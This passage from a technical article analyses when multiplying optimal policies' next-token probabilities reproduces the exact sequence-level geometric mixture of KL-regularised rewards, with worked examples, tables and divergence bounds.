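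Deterministic transitions allow a policy to produce $P^*$ at all. If a tool returned random results, the closed form for whole responses would reweight those results too, and no choice of tokens can do that. Whether the token-level product equals $P^*$ is a separate question that depends on the continuations.

Greedy search does not make the product exact either. It makes the output repeatable, but it does not change the probabilities that the policies assign to continuations, and the overlap depends on those probabilities.

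### Agreement after the decisive token

The continuation can be random as long as all the policies give it the same distribution, as in the earlier example with a bonus for a greeting. The overlap is then still 1. Optimal policies have the same distribution over continuations if the tokens already written determine every reward, because each policy then follows the reference policy to the end. The length of the continuation can vary too, since the policies give the same probability of stopping at each point.

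Suppose a response starts with a verdict, "yes" or "no", followed by an explanation that affects neither reward. Let $\beta=1$, and let the reference policy give each verdict probability 0.5. The first reward has $e^{r_1}=4$ for "yes" and 1 for "no", and the second has $e^{r_2}=1$ for "yes" and 9 for "no". Policy 1 therefore gives "yes" probability 0.8, and policy 2 gives it probability 0.1. After "yes", the reference policy gives explanation $x$ probability 0.7 and explanation $y$ probability 0.3. After "no", these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

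| Response | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Mixture $P^*$ | Token-level product $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, $x$ | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| yes, $y$ | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| no, $x$ | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| no, $y$ | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The policies assign very different probabilities to the verdicts, and the explanation is uncertain after either verdict. The token-by-token product still matches the sequence-level geometric mixture exactly, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4.

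*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, gives some evidence of how often training changes a model's next-token distribution within a response. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. On the trained models' own solutions to competition problems, the distributions before and after training were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed the distributions at many more positions.

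The average difference was largest at the start of a response and smaller in the middle, which resembles two models agreeing once the opening is settled. But it rose again near the end, which the team links to formatting and stopping, and individual responses had isolated differences throughout. Replacing a small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices was enough to reduce its accuracy to the original model's level. Even 2% of a thousand-token response is 20 tokens. If the step normaliser were 0.97 at 20 positions of every continuation and 1 elsewhere, the overlap would be $0.97^{20}\approx0.54$. This comparison was between a model and its starting point, and two models trained for different objectives may differ at more positions.

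### A bound for nearly fixed continuations

The result degrades gradually when continuations are only nearly fixed. Suppose that after each candidate token $v$, all the policies give the same continuation $c_v$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The overlap includes the term for $c_v$, so

$$1-\delta\;\le\;\prod_i\pi_i(c_v\mid sv)^{w_i}\;\le\;O(sv)\;\le\;1.$$

The average overlap $\bar O(s)$ lies in the same range. Since $P^*(v\mid s)/q(v\mid s)=O(sv)/\bar O(s)$, this ratio lies between $1-\delta$ and $1/(1-\delta)$, and therefore

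$$\big|\log P^*(v\mid s)-\log q(v\mid s)\big|\le-\log(1-\delta).$$

For $\delta=0.05$ the limit is about 0.051, so no next-token probability is off by more than about 5%. The error comes close to this limit if one rare token completely fixes the rest of the response and, after every common token, the policies put their remaining 5% of probability on different texts.

The errors also do not build up along the likely responses. Take the response $u=vc_v$, starting from the empty prefix $s_0$. By the formula for step normalisers,

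$$\frac{q(u)}{P^*(u)}=\frac{\bar O(s_0)}{Z(s_1)\cdots Z(s_{n-1})}.$$

Each normaliser in the denominator is at least the score of $c_v$'s token at that position. The product of these scores is the weighted product of the policies' probabilities for $c_v$, which is at least $1-\delta$. The numerator and denominator therefore both lie between $1-\delta$ and 1, so the log-probability of the complete response is also off by at most $-\log(1-\delta)$. This bound does not cover the unlikely continuations.

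The policies must favour the *same* continuation. Suppose policy 1 writes $x$ with probability 0.95 and $y$ with probability 0.05, and policy 2 does the reverse. Each policy is nearly deterministic, but with equal weights their overlap is only $2\sqrt{0.95\times0.05}\approx0.44$.

### How close real text comes

The condition is demanding because the probability $1-\delta$ covers everything up to the end of the response. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that a model that gives each token probability 0.9 reproduces a 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time. To reach 95%, a model needs an average per-token probability of about 99.9% over 50 tokens and 99.99% over 500.

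In a fixed format, a token near the end can determine the rest of the response. Once a model has filled in the last field of a form, only closing punctuation and the end marker remain, and software that enforces the format can make them certain. Filling in the first field usually leaves the later ones open.

Memorised passages are another candidate. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words, although most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books. Even memorised text can fall short of the 95% standard. Llama 1 models gave the exact 50-token continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of at most about 35%. With $1-\delta=0.35$, the bound allows next-token probabilities to be wrong by a factor of almost three. If a model then comments freely on a passage it has copied,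 the continuation includes the commentary too.

Reasoning is much further from meeting the condition, even though most of its tokens are predictable. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01, many of them word endings or parts of formulas, but a fifth had entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60–40 choice and close to the 0.69 of a fair coin toss. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with the most predictable 60% of tokens contributing almost nothing to the total entropy. Entropy adds up along a response, so if a fifth of the tokens in a thousand-token solution have entropy of at least 0.672, the total is at least 134, as much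 as for a choice between $10^{58}$ equally likely texts.

Training for helpfulness and safety makes text more predictable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the *branching factor*, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is the effective number of options at each step. Such training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. With settings that favour likely tokens, trained models had branching factors of 1.23 to 1.31 when reasoning about science and mathematics questions. A branching factor of 1.23 still gives about a billion effective continuations over 100 tokens. In story writing, one model still had a branching factor of 2.17 after preference training, which gives more than $10^{33}$ continuations over 100 tokens. The branching factor often falls as a response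 goes on, so late tokens come closer to fixing the rest than early ones.

The token-level product can be exact even when entropy is high, because randomness that the policies share leaves the overlap at 1. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens plan the reasoning, and that many of the others may only vary the phrasing or calculation. If all the policies vary their phrasing in the same way, this part of the entropy causes no error in the product.

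An experiment with GPT-2 suggests what happens when the policies do not share it. Chan and colleagues combined the model's predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Compared with the sequence-level mixture, the token-level product gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is a likely next token after both prompts, but it leaves open almost everything that could differ between their completions. "Carl" leaves far fewer possibilities, and one of them is Sagan, a physicist who also wrote books.

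## What if each objective is a sum of per-token scores?

Every reward can be written as a sum of per-token scores, so having that form does not guarantee that the token-level product is exact. The product is exact if the choice of a token affects neither the reference policy's distribution over later tokens nor the scores those tokens receive. This condition requires tokens at different positions to be independent and all responses to have the same length.

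### Every reward is a sum

Take any reward $r_i$ on complete responses, with optimal policy $\pi_i$. The closed form gives $r_i(u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}+\beta\log N_i$, and the chain rule splits both probabilities into next-token probabilities. With $s_{t-1}$ for the prefix before token $u_t$,

$$r_i(u)=\beta\log N_i+\sum_t\rho_i(s_{t-1},u_t),\qquad \rho_i(s,v)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)}.$$

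Every reward is therefore a constant plus a sum of these *log-ratio scores*. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same decomposition and use it to examine a preference-trained model token by token. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of whole summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratio scores changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere, although the training data never marked individual words. They acknowledge that the evidence is a handful of examples.

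The log-ratio scores are one way to divide a reward among tokens. *MAVIS* gives the last token the entire reward and all the others zero, so the reward is still a sum of per-token scores. It then sums the objectives' optimal token values using the user's weights. If those values are exact, its formula is the same as the token-level product and has the same error.

### Why adding the scores fails

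To see what goes wrong, count only the scores still to come. Let $W_i(s)$ be the soft value $V_i(s)$ minus the scores already earned in $s$. For the log-ratio scores,

$$W_i(s)=\beta\log\sum_c\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_i(c\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)}=\beta\log1=0.$$

This holds at every prefix and for every objective. For the weighted sum of the scores, the reference policy cancels because the weights sum to one:

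$$W_w(s)=\beta\log\sum_c\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(c\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)}\right)^{w_i}=\beta\log O(s).$$

Each separate objective has a remaining value of zero, but the weighted objective's remaining value is negative wherever the policies assign different probabilities to the rest of the response.

An equation from Rafailov and colleagues explains the difference. Suppose objective $i$ originally gives token $v$ the score $f_i(s,v)$, and let $W_i$ be the remaining soft value for those original scores. Then

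$$\rho_i(s,v)=f_i(s,v)+W_i(sv)-W_i(s).$$

A log-ratio score contains the token's own score plus the change in the total score policy $i$ can still obtain, so adding these scores across objectives is optimistic in the same way as averaging action values.

The same failure occurs in reinforcement learning with ordinary step-by-step rewards. Hunt and colleagues tested agents on an 8-by-8 grid where the total reward is a discounted sum over steps. Averaging the action values worked well when one task drew the agent left and the other drew it up, since it could do both. When the tasks drew it left and right, the combined policy did not commit to either direction and performed poorly. Each step changes the agent's position and therefore which rewards it can reach.

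### Scores taken from another model

Per-token scores can mislead even when there is only one objective, if a developer uses them with a different model from the one they belong to. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a reward model whose score for a response is a log-probability, $\log\pi_r(u)$, which splits into a sum over tokens. Their formula for complete responses is exact. For generation they multiply next-token probabilities instead,

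$$\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid s)\,\pi_r(v\mid s)^{1/\beta},$$

and normalise at every step. They adopt this rule because the formula resembles earlier methods for combining language models. Their theorem proves something else, namely that every reward is equivalent to some log-probability, so the form of the reward model rules out no optimal policy.

The token rule can differ from the exact formula even when every response has the same reward. Suppose the base model starts with $a$ or $b$ equally often, and that $a$ has one possible ending while $b$ has two equally likely ones. The reward model that represents this reward gives all three responses probability 1/3, so it starts with $b$ with probability 2/3. With $\beta=1$, the exact formula returns the base model, which starts with $b$ half the time, but the token rule starts with $b$ with probability 2/3. The discrepancy arises because the reward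 model's next-token scores are based on weighting all possible endings equally, rather than by the base model's probabilities.

A real reward model would not be this uniform, since Xu and colleagues fine-tune theirs from a language model on a limited number of comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to those of a model trained with direct preference optimization in 48% of cases and judged them worse in 45%. For helpfulness and harmlessness together, the method did about as well as retraining for each set of weights. Neither comparison measures how far the method is from the exact formula.

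*Proxy tuning* has the same problem. It multiplies a base model's next-token probabilities by a power of the ratio $\pi_{\text{proxy}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the proxy is a trained model, often a smaller one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its own reference. Rafailov and colleagues show that this adds the proxy's log-ratio scores to the base model. But those scores have a remaining value of zero only when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generates the continuations. If the base model generates different ones, the remaining value can vary between next tokens, and proxy tuning leaves it out.

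### What is needed in addition

For scores $f_i(s,v)$ of any kind, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a recursion that becomes, for text,

$$W_i(s)=\beta\log\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{(f_i(s,v)+W_i(sv))/\beta}.$$

*From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) proves a similar result for text by induction, working backwards from the end marker. The scores already earned cancel in the formula for the overlap, which leaves

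$$\log O(sv)=\frac{W_w(sv)-\sum_iw_iW_i(sv)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose that, given the prefix $s$, the choice of $v$ doesn't affect the reference policy's distribution over the later tokens or their scores. Then $W_w(sv)$ and every $W_i(sv)$ don't depend on $v$, so the overlaps are equal. If this holds at every prefix, the token-level product is exact. This is an instance of the shift condition, because choosing $v$ adds $f_i(s,v)$ to each total reward and leaves its spread unchanged.

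When the requirement applies at every prefix, no token can influence anything after it. Whatever came before, the reference policy must therefore draw the token at position $t$ from the same distribution $p_t$, and objective $i$ must score it with the same function $f_{i,t}$. The length must also be fixed, because choosing the end marker instead of another token changes what follows.

For $n$ positions one can also prove exactness directly. The reference probability and the exponential of the reward are both products over positions, so each optimal policy is too:

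$$\pi_i(u)=\prod_{t=1}^n\pi_{i,t}(u_t),\qquad \pi_{i,t}(v)\ \text{is proportional to}\ p_t(v)\,e^{f_{i,t}(v)/\beta}.$$

The step normaliser at position $t$ is $Z_t=\sum_v\prod_i\pi_{i,t}(v)^{w_i}$, which does not depend on the prefix. Every response has the same $n$ positions, so its normalisers always multiply to $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n$. The token-level product is therefore exact by the condition on step normalisers, for any weights and any $\beta$.

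In a two-token example, policy 1 writes $x$ with probability 0.9 and $y$ with probability 0.1 at both positions, and policy 2 writes each with probability 0.5. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the two policies' probabilities is $\sqrt{0.45}\approx0.671$ for $x$ and $\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.224$ for $y$. The normaliser at each step is the sum of these, about 0.894, so the product of the two normalisers is 0.8 for every response.

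| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Square root of product | Mixture $P^*$ | Token-level product $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xx$ | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| $xy$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| $yx$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| $yy$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that writes both letters equally often, these policies are optimal if the first objective scores each x as $\log9$ and each y as 0, and the second scores both letters as 0. The next two examples keep $\beta=1$ and the equal weights.

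### A token that changes what the reference writes next

We can keep the same scores but let the first letter affect the second. The reference policy still starts with $x$ or $y$ equally often, and after $x$ it still writes either letter with probability 0.5, but after $y$ it now always writes $x$. Policy 2 has a reward of zero everywhere, so it is identical to the reference.

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Mixture $P^*$ | Token-level product $q$ |
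|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xx$ | 0.750 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.518 |
| $xy$ | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| $yx$ | 0.167 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.309 |

The policies can disagree about the second letter only after $x$. The overlap is 0.894 after $x$ and 1 after $y$, so the token-level product starts with $x$ too often, with probability 0.691 instead of 0.667.

A fixed word list has this problem. Suppose one objective subtracts a point for each swear word and another adds a point for each technical term. Neither score depends on context, but the reference policy's later words depend heavily on its earlier ones. The two objectives can disagree more after an opening that leads to a technical explanation than after one that leads to a short apology.

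A token can influence later tokens without causing an error, because the overlaps can still happen to be equal. If the reference policy gave $x$ probability 0.1 after $y$, policy 1 would give it probability 0.5. The overlap after $y$ would be $\sqrt{0.05}+\sqrt{0.45}\approx0.894$, the same as after $x$, and the product would be exact.

### A score that depends on the previous token

Now suppose the reference policy assigns each letter probability 0.5 at both positions, regardless of what came before. The first objective gives $\log9$ for an $x$ that follows another $x$, and zero otherwise. The second objective is still zero everywhere.

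After a first $x$, policy 1 writes $x$ with probability 0.9 and policy 2 with probability 0.5. After a first $y$, they agree. The average of $e^{r_1}$ is $(9+1)/2=5$ after $x$ and 1 after $y$, so policy 1 starts with $x$ with probability $5/6$. The token-level product combines this with policy 2's probability of $1/2$ and gets

$$\frac{\sqrt5}{\sqrt5+1}\approx0.691.$$

Under the weighted reward, the corresponding averages are $(3+1)/2=2$ and 1, so the optimal policy starts with $x$ with probability $2/3$. The error is the same as in the previous example.

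Scores for text usually depend on context in this way, because a word's effect on helpfulness or harmlessness depends on the words around it. But again, the dependence matters only if it makes the overlaps unequal. Suppose the first objective gives $\log9$ for repeating the previous letter, whether that was $x$ or $y$. Policy 1 then repeats the letter nine times out of ten, and policy 2 repeats it half the time. Both overlaps are 0.894, so the token-by-token product is exact.

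### A random length

In the final case, the reference policy draws its tokens independently and the scores depend only on the token, but the response ends at random. At every step, each policy stops with probability 0.5. Policy 1 writes $x$ with probability 0.45 and $y$ with probability 0.05, and policy 2 swaps these two probabilities. Cotterell and colleagues use the same length distribution for their simplest language model, in which a response of $m$ tokens before the end marker has probability $2^{-(m+1)}$. The length needs no cap because all the sums converge.

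With equal weights, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=0.5$ for stopping and $\sqrt{0.45\times0.05}=0.15$ for each of $x$ and $y$. The normaliser is 0.8 at every step, so the token-level product always stops with probability $0.5/0.8=0.625$.

For the exact mixture we need the overlap. Every unfinished prefix has the same possible futures, so $O$ is the same at all of them, and the recursion becomes

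$$O=0.5\times1+(0.15+0.15)\,O,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad O=\frac{0.5}{0.7}\approx0.714.$$

The mixture therefore stops with probability $0.5/O=0.7$.

| Tokens before stopping | Each policy | Token-level product $q$ | Mixture $P^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.234 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.0046 | 0.0017 |
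| Expected number | 1 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

The two policies have the same stopping probabilities, yet both combinations stop sooner than either policy. The log-ratio scores explain this. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that writes $x$ and $y$ equally often, $x$ scores $\log1.8$ for one objective and $\log0.2$ for the other, and $y$ does the reverse. The weighted score is about −0.51 for either letter and 0 for stopping, so each additional letter lowers the total score. The token-level product accounts for the reduction from the next token but not from the tokens after it.

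Padding the responses to a common length would not help. Only padding can follow the end marker, so the overlap after it would still be 1.

The effect can be much larger for long responses. Suppose both policies stop with probability $h$ at each step, and let $k$ be the overlap between their choices of the next token when they continue. The same calculation gives these formulas:

| | Token-level product $q$ | Mixture $P^*$ |
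|---|---|---|
| Probability of stopping | $\dfrac{h}{h+(1-h)k}$ | $1-(1-h)k$ |
| Expected number of tokens before stopping | $\dfrac{(1-h)k}{h}$ | $\dfrac{(1-h)k}{1-(1-h)k}$ |

The token-level product's responses are $1/O$ times as long on average as the mixture's. With $h=0.01$, each policy's responses average 99 tokens. If the policies' choices overlap by $k=0.99$, which is close agreement at each step, the product's responses average about 98 tokens and the mixture's only about 49. The shorter responses are optimal for the weighted reward that the policies represent, because that reward subtracts a little for every token on which the policies differ, though a user might well prefer the longer ones.

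### Responses made of separate fields

Independence between larger units also limits the sources of error. Suppose a response has a fixed number of fields, and each policy fills in each field independently of the other fields. The overlap at a prefix is then the overlap for the rest of the current field multiplied by the overlaps of all the later fields. The later fields contribute the same factor whatever token comes next, so normalisation removes it. Only disagreement about the rest of the current field can therefore make a next-token probability wrong.

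If every field takes a single token, such as "yes" or "no", the product is exact for the whole form. If the fields contain free text, the separator at the end of each field acts like an end marker, and the product tends to make each field too long. In real language models, the probabilities for a field can also depend on earlier fields. For example, a model may be more likely to write "yes" after several "yes" answers, and then the fields are no longer independent.

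## How large does the gap become when the conditions fail?

The gap between the token-level product and the mixture can range from negligible to infinite. Its size depends on how much the product of the step normalisers varies between responses, not on how small that product is.

### The divergence between the two distributions

Let $W(u)=Z(s_0)Z(s_1)\cdots Z(s_{n-1})$ be the product of the step normalisers along a response $u$, so that $q(u)/P^*(u)=C/W(u)$. Since $q(u)\,W(u)=\prod_i\pi_i(u)^{w_i}$, and these weighted products sum to $C$, the average of $W$ over responses sampled from $q$ is $C$. Therefore

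$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P^*)=\sum_u q(u)\log\frac{C}{W(u)}=\log\mathbb E_q[W]-\mathbb E_q[\log W].$$

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the two are equal only if $W$ has the same value for every response. This is the same exactness condition as before, and when it fails, the formula gives the size of the gap. Because $W$ is the ratio of the two distributions up to a constant, *PoEM* also uses it to reweight samples from $q$.

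If $\log W$ varies little, expanding the exponential in $\mathbb E_q[e^{\log W}]$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P^*)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_q(\log W).$$

In the worked example with responses $ae$, $bx$ and $by$, $W$ is 1 after $a$ and 0.6 after $b$, and $q$ gives $a$ and $b$ probability $\tfrac12$ each. The divergence is $\log0.8-\tfrac12\log0.6\approx0.032$, and half the variance of $\log W$ is about 0.033.

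### What the gap costs

The regularised objective for a single reward equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the optimal policy. The same identity holds for the weighted reward, whose optimal policy is $P^*$. Writing $J_w$ for its objective, we get

$$J_w(P^*)-J_w(q)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P^*).$$

In the worked example with $\beta=1$, the mixture's objective is −0.223 and the token-level product's is −0.255, a loss of 0.032, matching the formula. The mixture's average reward is about 0.064 higher, but the penalty for its greater divergence from the reference policy offsets half of that gain.

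The loss also splits into contributions from single tokens. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states this for reinforcement learning in general and credits it to papers from 2017 and 2020. The loss of any policy is $\beta$ times the sum of its next-action divergences from the optimal policy, averaged over the states that the policy itself visits. Liu discounts later steps, while *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the version for a fixed number of steps without discounting, which suits text. For the token-level product, the contribution of a prefix $s$ is

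$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,P^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\log\bar O(s)-\sum_v q(v\mid s)\log O(sv).$$

In the worked example, the entire loss comes from the first token. After $b$, the product and the mixture both give $x$ and $y$ equal probability.

### One disputed branch that grows longer

Suppose that $b$ leads to $n$ independent letters instead of one. Each letter is $x$ with probability 0.9 under policy 1 and 0.1 under policy 2, and otherwise $y$. Both policies still start with $a$ or $b$ equally often, and $a$ still has only the ending $e$.

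Each disputed letter multiplies the overlap after $b$ by 0.6, so $O(b)=0.6^n$ and the mixture's probability of starting with $b$ is $0.6^n/(1+0.6^n)$. For the token-level product, this probability is 0.5 for every $n$.

| Disputed letters $n$ | Exact probability of $b$ | Token-level probability of $b$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,P^*)$ | Half the variance of $\log W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
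| 2 | 0.265 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 1.87 | 3.26 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.5 | 4.42 | 13.05 |

With $\beta=1$ and the reference policy choosing all letters evenly, each disputed letter has a weighted reward of about −0.51. The product enters the branch half the time and then receives this reward for all $n$ letters, so its objective is about $-0.255\,n$. The mixture can avoid $b$ almost entirely, which adds at most $\log2\approx0.69$ to its divergence from the reference. At $n=10$, the objective is about −2.55 for the product and −0.69 for the mixture.

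Because $q$ chooses $a$ and $b$ equally often, the divergence has a simple form. If $D=\log O(a)-\log O(b)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P^*)=\log\cosh\frac D2.$$

For small $D$ this is about $D^2/8$, which is half the variance of $\log W$. For large $D$ it is about $D/2-\log2$, so each further disputed letter adds about 0.255. The same function appears in Liu's lower bound for a learner who cannot tell which of two actions is better. In that bound, the loss is quadratic in the error of the action values while the error is below $\beta$, and linear once the error is well above $\beta$.

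$D$ depends only on the difference between the branches. If $a$ also leads to $n$ letters on which the policies differ in the same way, both overlaps are $0.6^n$, $D$ is zero and the product is exact. With 100 such letters after $a$ and 101 after $b$, the overlaps are below $10^{-21}$, but the divergence is 0.032, the same as with none after $a$ and one after $b$. The product is therefore exact even for a long response on which the policies differ throughout, if they differ equally on all the alternatives.

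The divergence in the other direction behaves differently. For any distribution $P$ over responses, substituting $\log q(u)=\sum_i w_i\log\pi_i(u)-\log W(u)$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi_i)+\mathbb E_P[\log W].$$

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) derives a similar identity for a single model restricted to the standard tokenization and renormalised at every step. Since $W\le1$ for non-negative weights, the token-level product is at least as close to $P$, in this direction, as the separate policies are on average. Setting $P=P^*$ shows that $\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,q)$ is at most $-\log C$. In the table's example it never exceeds $\log2$, because the product still gives half of its probability to $ae$, the mixture's most likely response. The loss in the objective depends instead on $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P^*)$, which is large when the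 product often generates responses that the mixture almost never would.

This loss has no upper limit that holds for all policies. In a table of theoretical properties, Hunt and colleagues do not list the uncorrected combination as optimal or as having a bounded loss. They prove that a different method, which scores each action by the best value any of the separate policies would achieve on the combined task, does at least as well as every separate policy.

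The token-level product can do worse than one of its policies alone. In the example with ten disputed letters, suppose policy 1 starts with $b$ with probability 0.1 and policy 2 with probability 0.9. The product still starts with $b$ half the time, because both first letters get the same score, $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}$. Its loss is still 1.87, while policy 1 alone has a loss of 0.56 because it mostly avoids the disputed branch.

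### Many small differences

The gap can also grow through many small choices. Let a response consist of $m$ independent blocks, each a copy of the original worked example, so every block is $ae$, $bx$ or $by$. All responses have $2m$ letters. Since $W$ is a product of independent factors, one per block, the divergences add up to about $0.032\,m$.

With 100 blocks, the divergence is about 3.2. The token-level product starts about 50 of them with $b$, while the mixture starts about 37 or 38 with $b$. The error in each next-token probability is the same as in a one-block response, but the difference becomes easy to see over a long response.

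*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for samplers that discard unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. Both usually renormalise at every step. The divergence between the resulting distribution and the one normalised once over all remaining responses can grow in proportion to the maximum length $T$, in either direction. The paper also gives an upper bound of $T\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest share of probability that the sampler keeps at any step.

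The same argument works for the token-level product with non-negative weights. If every step normaliser is at least $z$ and no response has more than $T$ tokens, then $W\ge z^T$. Since $C\le1$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P^*)=\log C-\mathbb E_q[\log W]\le T\log\frac1z.$$

This bound is crude because it includes all the disagreement between the policies, even the part that is the same for all responses and therefore causes no error. In the example with blocks, $z=0.6$ and $T=2m$, so the bound is about $1.02\,m$, more than thirty times the actual divergence.

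### A bound for each step

A sharper bound uses the overlaps. Suppose that at a prefix $s$ the largest overlap after any allowed next token is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the smallest. The average overlap $\bar O(s)$ lies between the two. Since $P^*(v\mid s)/q(v\mid s)=O(sv)/\bar O(s)$,

$$\big|\log P^*(v\mid s)-\log q(v\mid s)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

for every next token $v$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, no next-token probability is off by more than about 10%.

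The divergence at that step is smaller still. Hoeffding's lemma states that if a random variable $X$ stays within an interval of length $\varepsilon$, then $\log\mathbb E\,e^X\le\mathbb E X+\varepsilon^2/8$. Taking $X=\log O(sv)$, with $v$ sampled from $q$, shows that the step contributes at most $\varepsilon^2/8$. If the same $\varepsilon$ holds at every prefix of responses with at most $T$ tokens, then

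$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P^*)\le\frac{T\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 500 tokens, the divergence is at most about 0.63. In the worked example, $\varepsilon\approx0.51$ at the first token, and the bound $\varepsilon^2/8\approx0.0326$ is only slightly above the true value of 0.0323.

The bound from Hoeffding's lemma is less accurate when the unusual overlap belongs to a rare token. Liu uses a bound that accounts for rarity. If the overlaps differ by a factor of at most $e$, the divergence at one step is at most three quarters of the variance of $\log O(sv)$ under $q$. Suppose a token with probability 0.01 has an overlap $e$ times smaller than all the others. The true divergence is then about 0.0037, while the variance bound gives 0.0074 and Hoeffding's lemma gives 0.125.

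Neither bound helps much where a long response may stop, because the end marker's overlap of 1 can make $\varepsilon$ very large.

### Unequal weights and strong regularisation

The gap vanishes as one weight approaches one. To see how fast, recall that $-\log O(s)$ is the smallest weighted sum of divergences between a distribution over continuations and the policies. Choosing policy 1 as that distribution can only give a larger sum, so

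$$-\log O(sv)\le\sum_{i\ne1}w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid sv)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid sv)\big),$$

where the divergences are over complete continuations. As the other weights go to zero, so does the right-hand side. All overlaps approach 1, and both $q$ and $P^*$ approach policy 1.

The bound $\varepsilon$ on the next-token error therefore shrinks at least in proportion to the remaining weight. The divergence depends on its square, so it shrinks faster. These are the values for the original worked example with one disputed letter:

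| $w_1$ | Overlap after $b$ | Exact probability of $b$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,P^*)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.032 |
| 0.75 | 0.693 | 0.409 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 0.847 | 0.459 | 0.0034 |
| 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.496 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Hunt and colleagues say that equal weights typically give about the largest divergence. But a small weight does not guarantee small errors when the text is long. If two policies diverge by 0.1 per token over a 1,000-token continuation, the total divergence is 100, and even a weight of 0.01 allows next-token errors of up to $\varepsilon=1$.

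Stronger regularisation also shrinks the gap if the rewards stay the same. The logarithms of the overlaps are proportional to $1/\beta^2$ by the variance formula for small rewards, so the divergence is proportional to $1/\beta^4$ and the loss to $1/\beta^3$. When $\beta$ is large, doubling it therefore divides the loss by about eight. With the rewards from the worked example, the loss is 0.032 at $\beta=1$, 0.005 at $\beta=2$ and 0.0007 at $\beta=4$.

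### Continuations with no text in common

The token-level product can generate a prefix that has zero probability under the sequence-level mixture. For example, it can generate $b$ even when one policy writes only $x$ after $b$ and the other writes only $y$. The policies may also become incompatible only several tokens after the prefix.

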